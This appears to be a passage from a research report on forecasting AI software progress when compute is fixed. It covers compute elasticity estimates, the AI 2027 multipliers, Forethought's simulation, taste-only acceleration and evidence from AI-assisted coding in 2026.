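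These comparisons mix up the effect of compute with differences between agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) avoided that problem by comparing runs with the same agent and model, and found a correlation of +0.55 between compute use and score across 312 runs. Even this doesn't show that more compute caused the better scores, because an agent whose search is going well may keep going and so use more compute. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that used more resources also did slightly better, but most of the gains came in the first nine hours. After that, they spent more of their compute on debugging and repeating similar experiments.

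The cost-share method doesn't work well for agents either. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which would suggest an ε of 0.7 to 0.9. But the agents had constant access to a large set of chips and probably used them inefficiently, so their spending doesn't show what an extra experiment was worth.

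Waste could distort a randomised trial as well. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that agents spent only 52% of their GPU time on work that the answer needed and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the chips idle for the remaining 26%. Such an agent might lose a third of its chips and hardly slow down, giving an ε near zero that reflects bad scheduling more than research. Telling agents to keep every chip busy didn't solve the problem, but a purpose-built control program removed over 80% of the extra time they took. Experimenters should use a program like this before they vary the compute budget.

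The other pieces of a good experiment already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that counts data generation, training and evaluation against an agent's total budget, which an experimenter can change while holding everything else fixed. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs on the NanoGPT task with 18 models, so 140 runs is realistic. Every run had eight H200 chips, though, so the company varied the AI researcher but not the hardware. *From Search to Research* (2026) combines different models with different research budgets, as an estimate of σ would require, but it is about predicting financial returns. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has varied the budget for an agent's own reasoning, but that increases AI labour rather than experiment compute.

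An experimenter should give the same agent randomly chosen numbers of chips and measure how long the agent takes to reach a fixed improvement. Comparing total progress after a fixed time would understate ε, because the runs with more compute would reach the harder improvements sooner. Repeating the experiment with more agents in parallel would show whether ε rises as labour increases, as it does when σ is below 1.

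A test on NanoGPT still couldn't show which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is correct. The model trains in less than two minutes, so even an agent with few chips can run many full-scale experiments. To find out whether research needs experiments near the size of the largest models, researchers would also have to vary the target model's size and check which discoveries from small runs still helped at the larger size.

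## Adjusting the elasticity for automated researchers

The survey and spending estimates of ε describe companies where people did most of the research. During a takeoff, AI systems do most of it, and they might learn the same things with far less compute. A forecaster has to decide whether this efficiency would only speed up research on a given stock of chips, or also change how much research slows when chips run short.

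Using compute more efficiently can speed up research without changing how much it slows when compute falls. Suppose AI workers find a way to run every experiment with half the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with ε at 0.4, this has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so research goes 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times as fast. Losing nine tenths of the chips still makes research 2.5 times slower, as it did before the improvement.

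Under a CES formula with a negative ρ, needing less compute per experiment lowers ε, because compute becomes less scarce relative to labour. With ρ at −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour raises ε from 0.40 to 0.73. If each experiment also needs only a tenth as much compute, ε rises to 0.63 instead, still well above the figure for human researchers.

### Ways to save experiment compute

In their forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland list the possible compute savings. They imagine a superhuman coder, an AI that codes experiments 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. 5% of the company's compute is enough to run 30 copies for each human researcher. People still choose the experiments. Coding speeds up about a hundredfold, but each experiment takes as long to run as before, so most of the gain has to come from using the chips better.

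Concentrating compute on one project saves the most. If the code for the next experiment is ready when the last one finishes, the best project can use all the chips for a while without leaving them idle.

AI coders can also look for smaller experiments that answer the same question, and shift effort to research that needs little compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

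Frontier companies also waste some compute because even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. AI workers could check the code for bugs beforehand, watch the results and stop a run once the answer is clear. They could also build more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

| Change | Effect on research speed |
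|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on one project | 1.5–3× |
| Smaller experiments, research that needs little compute | 1.2–2× |
| Fewer bugs, early stopping, busier chips | 1.2–2× |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5× |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8–1× |
| Combined | 5.8× (90% interval 3.4–10×) |

The combined interval is too narrow. Treating the five ranges as independent gives almost exactly this interval, but their errors are probably related, because anyone who overrates fast coding will do so in most of the five estimates. If all five errors moved together, the interval would run from 1.9 to 18.

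Kokotajlo and Lifland use 5× in their forecast and call it a guess. They think it could be too low because the list may leave out other uses of AI coders, such as building better training environments, and doesn't count any help with choosing experiments. They also see reasons it could be too high. Analysis and planning may hold up research sooner than they expect, and the same method gave 417× for a superhuman AI researcher, which they didn't believe. Their other two methods gave 26× and 24× for that researcher, and they settled on 25×. The first method's result was about 17 times higher, so its estimate for AI coders may also be too high.

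The later AI Futures formula provides a rough check. If speed counts in full and the number of copies counts only as its square root, the same superhuman coder multiplies experiment throughput by about 3.8, which is lower than 5× but inside the original interval.

### Why the savings can raise the elasticity

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that saving compute speeds up research proportionally, which is true only if ε is close to 1. If ε is 0.4, halving the compute each experiment uses speeds up research by a factor of 1.3, and reaching 2×, the top of their range, would require cutting that compute by a factor of 5.7. Their estimate for concentrating compute also implies an ε of 1. So a forecaster who adopts the fivefold speedup shouldn't keep an ε of 0.40 for the period after it.

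A shortage of compute also slows a team less if the team has been wasting some, because it can cut the waste first. A human team that loses half its chips can cancel its weakest experiments and stop letting failed runs continue overnight. The same loss would slow AI workers more if they had already made these cuts.

Better research taste, by contrast, makes each experiment more valuable at any level of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how fast research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the best employee, compared with if everyone were as good as the median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four times. They attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments.

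In the AI Futures model, better taste leaves ε unchanged. How far taste can improve is much less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI could be at least a thousand times better than top humans at selecting experiments alone, mainly because they see no sharp diminishing returns among the best humans. Differences among humans are weak evidence about abilities so far beyond the human range.

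### Interviews with researchers

Forethought's interviews covered the same savings. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five researchers, found through their professional networks, to imagine a company with 30 fast AI copies of every employee. The researchers estimated how quickly the company would make several years' worth of normal progress, then considered specific ways round the compute bottleneck.

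| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" | little |
| 5 | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

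Most of the five researchers named experiment running time as the main constraint, but they disagreed about nearly every way around it. One thought GPU use was already so well optimised that better allocation would hardly help, while Researcher 3 expected at least a tenfold gain from better allocation. One argued that noisy results limit how good anyone can be at choosing experiments, and that many people already choose them well. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could matter a great deal.

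Multiplying the separate factors gives a poor estimate of the total. Researcher 3's factors multiply to between 400 and 20,000, compared with a direct estimate of 20, and Researcher 5's multiply to only about 1.5, compared with a direct estimate of 3 to 10. Most of the factors cover only the experimental part of a project, so their product needn't match the overall pace. But gaps this large suggest that people can't estimate the separate factors reliably.

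The researchers also disagreed about whether the bottleneck would ease with time. Researcher 1 expected three years of progress to take two, a speedup of 1.5, but 30 years of progress to take ten, a speedup of 3. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup over the first three years of progress, but only about a threefold speedup over ten years of progress. The speedup could rise as a company gradually reorganises around abundant labour, or fall as it uses up the easy gains.

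All these answers are probably too high for a forecast with fixed compute, because in the scenario compute kept growing and the AI workers had their own chips. Forethought also warns that its sample leans towards people who expect fast progress.

### Cheaper experiments or bigger ones

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the compute shortage by themselves, because doubling software efficiency lets a company train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. The number of experiments can therefore grow even when the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

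A sceptic can reply that studying GPT-2 doesn't help anyone improve a frontier model. If each useful experiment must take something like 1% of the company's compute, a company with a fixed number of chips can't run more such experiments, however good its algorithms become. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2.

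Davidson replies much as he did to the XLab argument. He says that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments fell.

That steady progress is good evidence against a hard limit, but weaker evidence that near-frontier experiments don't matter, because research staff grew over the same decade and could have made up for the lost experiments. There is also evidence that some algorithms help only at large scale, which suggests that extrapolating from small experiments will sometimes fail, and researchers may not know in advance when.

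A model can cover the whole range of views with one extra exponent, φ:

R = L^(1−ε) × (C × S^φ)^ε

At φ = 1, the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, as Davidson suggests, while at φ = 0 it never falls because experiments have to stay near frontier size. The law of motion then uses β − εφ in place of β. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.83, Davidson's view would lower the difficulty exponent to 0.43, and software progress would accelerate much more easily.

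A modeller can easily count that correction twice, because experiments also came to need less compute during the years used to estimate β. A modeller who fitted β to raw chip counts has already included this benefit, and should either leave φ at zero or estimate β again. Under a CES formula, reducing the compute needed per experiment also raises the ceiling on research effort as software improves.

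### AI workers need chips too

A shortage of chips also reduces the number of automated researchers a company can run. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the leading company in their scenario will have the equivalent of 10 million H100s in 2027, and that 5% of them could run about 200,000 copies of an automated researcher. If the company lost nine tenths of its chips and spread the loss evenly across its uses of compute, it could run about 20,000 copies.

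Let s be the share of labour's contribution that comes from AI workers. If experiments and AI workers lose chips in the same proportion, the elasticity of research effort to all of those chips is

ε + s(1 − ε)

If ε is 0.4, the adjusted elasticity is 0.4 when people do all the work, 0.7 when AI supplies half of labour's contribution, and 1 when AI supplies all of it. A tenfold loss of compute then makes research 2.5, 5 or 10 times slower, respectively.

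A company could soften this by keeping all its AI researchers running. Suppose AI does all the research, with 5% of the research chips running the AI researchers and the other 95% running experiments. After a tenfold cut in chips, keeping every AI researcher would take half the remaining chips and leave experiments with a nineteenth of what they had. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, research would keep 31% of its speed, instead of the 10% it would keep if both uses were cut tenfold.

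The protection works only because the workers use so few chips. Under the same formula, a fully automated company would do best to give its workers 60% of the research chips. With that split, no reallocation would do better than an even cut, and the slowdown would again be tenfold.

Companies may be moving that way. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They found no data on how large that share is at any company.

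### Evidence from 2026

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

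Research as a whole has sped up much less. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. It also described the model as far from able to substitute for research staff. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

Anthropic says that outside testing was consistent with its September finding. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five test tasks. It relied mainly on the model's capabilities and did not directly measure the company's pace. METR was unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit.

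A compute bottleneck would explain why progress has sped up less than coding. If the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers quadrupled while experiment compute stayed the same, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speedup of 4^(1−ε), which is 2.3 at an ε of 0.40, 2 at 0.50 and 1.6 at 0.67. The AI Futures formula puts less weight on coding labour and gives only about 1.3. If the pace of development also includes gains from larger training runs, and these account for half of progress, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.

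Several other explanations fit just as well. The gain in output may be smaller than it looks, since lines of code measure only quantity. Some of the extra work is also work nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not previously considered them worth that much of an engineer's time.

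People are another possible bottleneck. Anthropic says human code review is already one, and that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much the whole can speed up. If coding took 40% of research time and became instant, research would go only 1.7 times as fast, even with unlimited chips.

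Research taste may be scarce as well. Anthropic asked Claude to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, treats experiment compute as one of five possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, compute for AI workers, training compute and data. Agents may also run out of easy improvements. When METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, the agents found the first gains cheaply but roughly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding gains at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1% speedup.

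Progress may also stall if AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process whose cost is the sum of two parts. If each part is half the cost and AI eliminates one, efficiency only doubles and stays there until somebody improves the other part. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

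They also estimate how close AI is to accelerating its own progress on fixed inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields 1% more software efficiency, progress accelerates once each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Even if researchers became four times as productive over that period, the gain was only 9% per point.

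That result is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that software efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho estimates, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But the 9% measures what researchers produce, and labour is only part of research effort. With ε at 0.4, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by about 5% per point, which is below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

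A forecaster can't infer ε from the missing doubling. If Anthropic is short of chips, ε is high. If it is short of reviewers or good ideas, extra chips would do little at present and ε is low, although it could rise quickly once AI took over the reviewing. A company short of chips should have a backlog of experiments ready to run, while one short of reviewers or ideas should have chips sitting idle for lack of experiments worth running. One of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute in March 2024, before coding agents were common. If compute is still the constraint, that backlog should have grown since, and companies could publish its length without revealing what was in it.

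## Forecasting takeoff with compute held fixed

A modeller can forecast a takeoff on fixed hardware by estimating how long people would need to make each advance without new chips, then dividing by how many times faster AI makes the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this for *AI 2027*, and their forecast is a good worked example because they published nearly every number.

The forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and defines three further milestones. The human-only years in the table are for a company that has the same staff and chips, gets no AI help, and can't do a bigger training run than the one that produced the coder. The progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves once the company uses AI at a given milestone's level.

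| Milestone | Ability | Human-only years to the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as the best human coder, 30× faster | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 | Mar 2027 (assumed) | Mar 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all AI research as well as the best human, 30× faster | 19 | 25 | Jul 2027 | Aug 2027 |
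| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than the best human researchers | 95 | 250 | Nov 2027 | Nov 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 | Apr 2028 | Dec 2027 |

The multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. If H is the number of human-only years in a step and the multiplier goes from a to b, the calendar time is about

t = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

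The calculated time for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30 years. For the last step, it is 0.16 years. Both match the simulation's medians. The calculated time for the first step is 0.40 years, compared with 0.3 in the simulation, because the 15% chance of skipping that step lowers the median.

The median times for the three steps add up to about ten months, but the simulated median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the coder because the distributions have long tails on the slow side. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

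Even that interval is too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% interval for the superhuman researcher's multiplier is 8 to 139. If the later multipliers scale with it, the formula gives about two years for a multiplier of 8 and four months for 139.

This calculation didn't produce the scenario's dates. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mostly explained the team's reasoning, partly because rewriting the story to fit a different speed would have taken a lot of work. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of 0.55 years and one year, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation.

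### Where the human-only years come from

The four-year estimate for the first step is a judgement based on several cases. The coder may lack skills that take no more compute to train than coding did, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think people would need about two years to fix this. They give a 30% chance that the missing skills need much more training compute. On fixed hardware, the company would then have to wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute needed, which they estimate would take about five years. Algorithms that need large scale would undermine the forecast most in this case, because the company couldn't use a bigger training run to find or exploit them.

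The next two figures come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to automate the median researcher at the leading company, and five more to match the best. Total research has then grown by a factor of 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so total research must grow by 1.5 squared:

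15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

If the first gap had taken people ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years. So a modeller who thinks fixed hardware makes the first gap harder to cross has to lengthen the later steps by much more.

### The compute penalty

The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher is based partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that digital copies of human researchers, working 30 times as fast on the same chips, would speed up research sevenfold. The speedup is much less than 30-fold because each copy has only a thirtieth of the compute per working day.

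Three more factors turn these copies into superhuman researchers. Thirty times as many workers in parallel triples the speed. Making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. The third factor, for the AIs' shared blind spots, ranges from 0.25 to 0.95, with a geometric mean of 0.49. The product is

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 = 26

They round this to 25, close to the result of a more direct survey, and derive the later multipliers from it. A jump in taste like the one from median to top researchers contributes a factor of 3.25. Two such jumps give a factor of about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they multiply this by a further eight.

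With constant elasticity, the first step is 30^(1−ε). The table shows the full calculation for three values of ε from the surveys, with the human-only years and the coder's multiplier of 5 unchanged.

| ε | Effect of 30× faster researchers | Superhuman researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Superintelligence | Months from coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 14× | 52× | 520× | 4,200× | 6 |
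| 0.445 | 6.6× | 24× | 240× | 1,900× | 10 |
| 0.70 | 2.8× | 10× | 100× | 820× | 20 |

Under the most compute-dependent estimate, the takeoff takes roughly twice as long but still happens, because the compute penalty applies only once. After that, research taste multiplies the speed by ten and then by eight, regardless of the number of chips.

This still understates how much ε matters. The factor of three for 30 times as many workers should also depend on compute, since those workers share the same chips. If the effective number of parallel workers is the square root of the actual number, the factor becomes 30^(0.5(1−ε)), which is 3.8, 2.6 and 1.7 for the three elasticities. The superhuman researcher's multiplier is then 66, 21 or 5.7, and takeoff lasts between 5.5 and 33 months. At the high elasticity, fully automating research would give only slightly more than the fivefold speedup from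 automating coding, which suggests that fivefold is too high if ε is 0.70.

### Two different baselines

Dividing human-only years by a progress multiplier works only if both refer to the same human-only company. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold hardware and staff fixed when they estimate the years. But in an appendix that defines the multiplier, they let the comparison company's staff and compute supply keep growing at historical rates. They limit growth in training runs in both cases, so the mismatch is mostly in staff and experiment compute.

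Under Cobb-Douglas, growing compute wouldn't change the multiplier, because it would speed up the company with AI and the company without it by the same factor. Under CES with a negative ρ, it would raise the multiplier, because abundant labour makes extra compute more valuable. Suppose ε is 0.4 today, ρ is −0.2 and AI multiplies labour a thousandfold. The multiplier is 20 on today's chips and 28 if both companies have three times as many. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this effect in a footnote and call their definition the least bad solution they found.

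Growth in the comparison company's staff has the opposite effect, since AI must then outperform a larger human workforce. The net error is probably modest over a one-year takeoff. But the definition also involves how many weeks of work without AI equal one week with it. At a multiplier of 250, that is nearly five years, and a company whose chips multiplied during those years would get much more done than one with a fixed number of chips. A forecaster who holds compute fixed should define both quantities for the staff and chips the company has when takeoff begins.

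### The condition for acceleration

The *AI 2027* forecast has acceleration built into its list of multipliers. A modeller can instead derive it from the law of motion, g = R / S^β. With Cobb-Douglas research effort, a fixed stock of chips and AI labour that grows in proportion to software efficiency,

g ∝ S^(1−ε) / S^β = S^(1−ε−β)

Growth speeds up if 1 − ε is greater than β. If r = 1/β is the number of software doublings from one doubling of research effort, the condition is

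r(1 − ε) > 1

r has to exceed 1.28 if ε is 0.22, 1.67 if ε is 0.40, and 3.33 if ε is 0.70.

Under CES, ε rises as labour grows, so the condition for accelerating progress can hold at first and fail later. Suppose r is 2.5, ε starts at 0.4 and ρ is −0.2. Progress accelerates until ε reaches 0.6, which happens after labour has grown 58-fold. If labour keeps pace with software, software will have doubled about six times by then, and each later doubling will take longer than the one before.

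The condition also depends on how much labour better software adds. Doubling training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model, which may add more labour than doubling the number of copies of the old one. If labour grows as S^ψ, the condition becomes ψr(1 − ε) > 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, puts ψ at about 2, between estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

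The value of ε can determine whether progress slows or accelerates. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r, 0.96, is for research effort as a whole, so it doesn't yet account for fixed compute. With their ε of 0.67 and a ψ of 2, the product is 0.64 and progress slows. With the same ψ and an ε of 0.40, the product is 1.15 and progress accelerates.

Some published values of r already include the penalty for fixed compute, so multiplying them by 1 − ε would count the penalty twice.

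| Estimate | r | Input | Allows for fixed compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | All research effort | No |
| Forethought, starting value | 1.4 | Researchers, while compute grew | No |
| Forethought, final value | 1.2 | AI labour | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | about 4 | Years of human research on fixed hardware | Yes |

Forethought's figure of 1.2 is the easiest to misuse. Its inverse, 0.83, works as β only in a formula where effort rises in proportion to labour. A modeller who combined it with an ε of 0.4 would get 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, which would change the forecast from mild acceleration to slowdown.

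Kokotajlo and Lifland base their estimate of r = 4 on the gap between the median and the best researcher. Crossing that gap takes 0.58 doublings of total research and makes progress about five times as fast. That is 2.3 doublings of speed, and 2.3 / 0.58 is about 4. The multipliers they actually use imply a lower r. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, total research grows 2.25-fold and the multiplier grows tenfold, so r is log 10 / log 2.25, or about 2.8. For the last step, r is about 1.6. They expect r to fall as software nears its limits, though in their median case progress accelerates all the way to superintelligence.

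They defend an r higher than Davidson's by arguing that he measures progress mainly by how little compute new algorithms need to match old systems. Old algorithms might need vastly more compute to match new systems, or might never match them, just as a human chess champion could study for billions of years without matching the best chess program. This is a fair criticism of the efficiency data, but it doesn't establish how much higher r should be. They also report the opposing view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect r to be near or below 1 after allowing for experiment compute and data, and expect efficiency to grow less than tenfold before any software explosion ends.

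### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2 by way of much higher values.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable models, not only more copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

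The cut in r from 4 to 3 is too small for Davidson and Houlden's model, which gives labour and compute equal weight in research. If the two grew equally fast in the period behind the estimate, half the measured return came from compute, and r should fall from 4 to 2. The remaining adjustments would then bring it to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models hasn't grown, so holding compute fixed would take less away from researchers. If only those experiments mattered, no cut would be needed and r would end at about 1.6. Whether progress accelerates at all in the central forecast therefore depends on which experiments matter, and company data haven't settled that.

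The simulation begins when an AI company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured in units of AI labour, has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling takes 11 days at the median. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first.

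The forecast assumes that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. In the median case, r drops below 1 after roughly two orders of magnitude of improvement, a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress begins to slow.

| Total AI progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
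|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Three years of total progress, counting both compute and software, increases effective compute about a thousandfold. If software accounts for half of recent progress, achieving the same increase without new chips takes six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

The one-year results depend heavily on the assumed initial speedup. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as usual on average, and 60% of the assumed range for the initial speedup is above six. Ten years of total progress requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and 17% of the range is above 20. So a model without feedback would give almost the same probabilities, because the runs that speed up roughly cancel those that slow down. Feedback matters more for short bursts. Without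 it, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress in four months would be impossible.

ε also has its largest effect on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden's simple formula for this speedup, which discounts parallel workers, is 30^(1.6(1−ε)). It gives 26 at an ε of 0.40, 15 with equal weights, and 5 at an ε of 0.70. Their median of 8 corresponds to an ε of 0.62. They chose a cautious value partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. A constant fivefold speedup would produce two and a half years of total progress in a year, just short of their first threshold.

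The simulation's three-month doubling time is based on efficiency gains made while hardware was growing. The simulation corrects r for this but not the doubling time, so its pace is probably somewhat too fast for a company whose training runs have stopped growing.

### Acceleration from research taste alone

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, progress also accelerates if research taste improves quickly enough, even when extra coding labour has become useless and the company has no new chips. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity.

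Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. On fixed hardware effective compute grows only through software. With experiment throughput also fixed, research effort rises only with taste:

g ∝ S^m / S^β

so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The compute elasticity isn't in this condition. A company with fewer chips would make slower progress at every point, but whether each doubling came faster than the last would depend only on how quickly taste improved and ideas got harder to find.

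Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same reasoning to answer the objection from Amdahl's law. If an AI chose much better experiments, researchers would learn more from each one, so the pace of research could more than double even if half of researchers' time went on coding that was no faster than before.

In the December 2025 version with Lifland's parameters, the median m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. Each doubling of the speedup from AI would take

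2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

times as long as the one before, so progress would slow. In 38% of simulations it accelerated. In 17%, each doubling took at most 0.7 times as long as the last, about as aggressive as the median case in *AI 2027*. The developers attribute most of the difference from *AI 2027* to slower improvement in taste, which they estimated from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

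The condition leaves out coding, which makes it stricter than it needs to be for a forecast with fixed hardware. In the fitted throughput formula, a 1% rise in coding labour raises throughput by 0.17% today, and by about 0.12% after labour has grown a thousandfold. If coding labour grew in proportion to software, even the smaller figure would raise the total from 0.248 to about 0.36, which is above β, and the median case would accelerate slightly for a while.

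The parameter estimates have since moved towards faster takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, draws on a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. In the evaluation's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the ratio of top to median human taste from 3.7 to 4.

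The update gives no new probability of a taste-only singularity. Scaling the December m by these changes gives a rough updated m, assuming that the December value was based on 2.1 and 3.7 and that β is still 0.315 for all three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top-to-median ratio | m | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, earlier | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
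| Lifland, latest | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On these assumptions, two of the three forecasters' central estimates are now on the accelerating side of the border, and Lifland's is close to it. The estimates moved this much after one preliminary evaluation, which suggests that the evidence constrains m only weakly.

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also slows its modeled takeoff by simulating the leading AI's training run, since a company has to retrain before it benefits from better algorithms. Forethought tested a similar change by having the company use some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and Forethought's one-year probabilities moved by no more than two percentage points. Halstead worries about other delays that the model leaves out, and gives a 25% chance that they would stretch even the fastest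 takeoffs to at least six months.

One commenter on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that taste comes from running experiments and goes out of date as research moves on. If so, a company with fixed compute would also acquire taste more slowly, and the compute elasticity would matter for acceleration after all. Estimates of m from past models don't test this argument, because those models improved while companies were running more and larger experiments every year.

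The model's published takeoff times assume that the company keeps adding chips throughout takeoff, so they aren't forecasts for fixed hardware. With Lifland's parameters, the December version gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. To forecast takeoff with fixed compute, a user has to stop growth in both experiment and training compute, since growth in either one would still speed up progress.

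## Forecasting what happens when compute stops growing

Computing power could stop growing years before AI does most of the research, leaving people to do much of the remaining work with the chips they already had. A forecast for this case needs the date when growth stops as well as an elasticity. In one model, a freeze in computing power delays full automation of coding by nine years if it starts in 2027, but the same freeze causes a delay of only one year if it starts in 2029.

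### Why growth might slow

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would slow because bigger projects take longer to build. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to pay for another. The pace of growth therefore depends on lead time, the time between planning a new model and deploying it.

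| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

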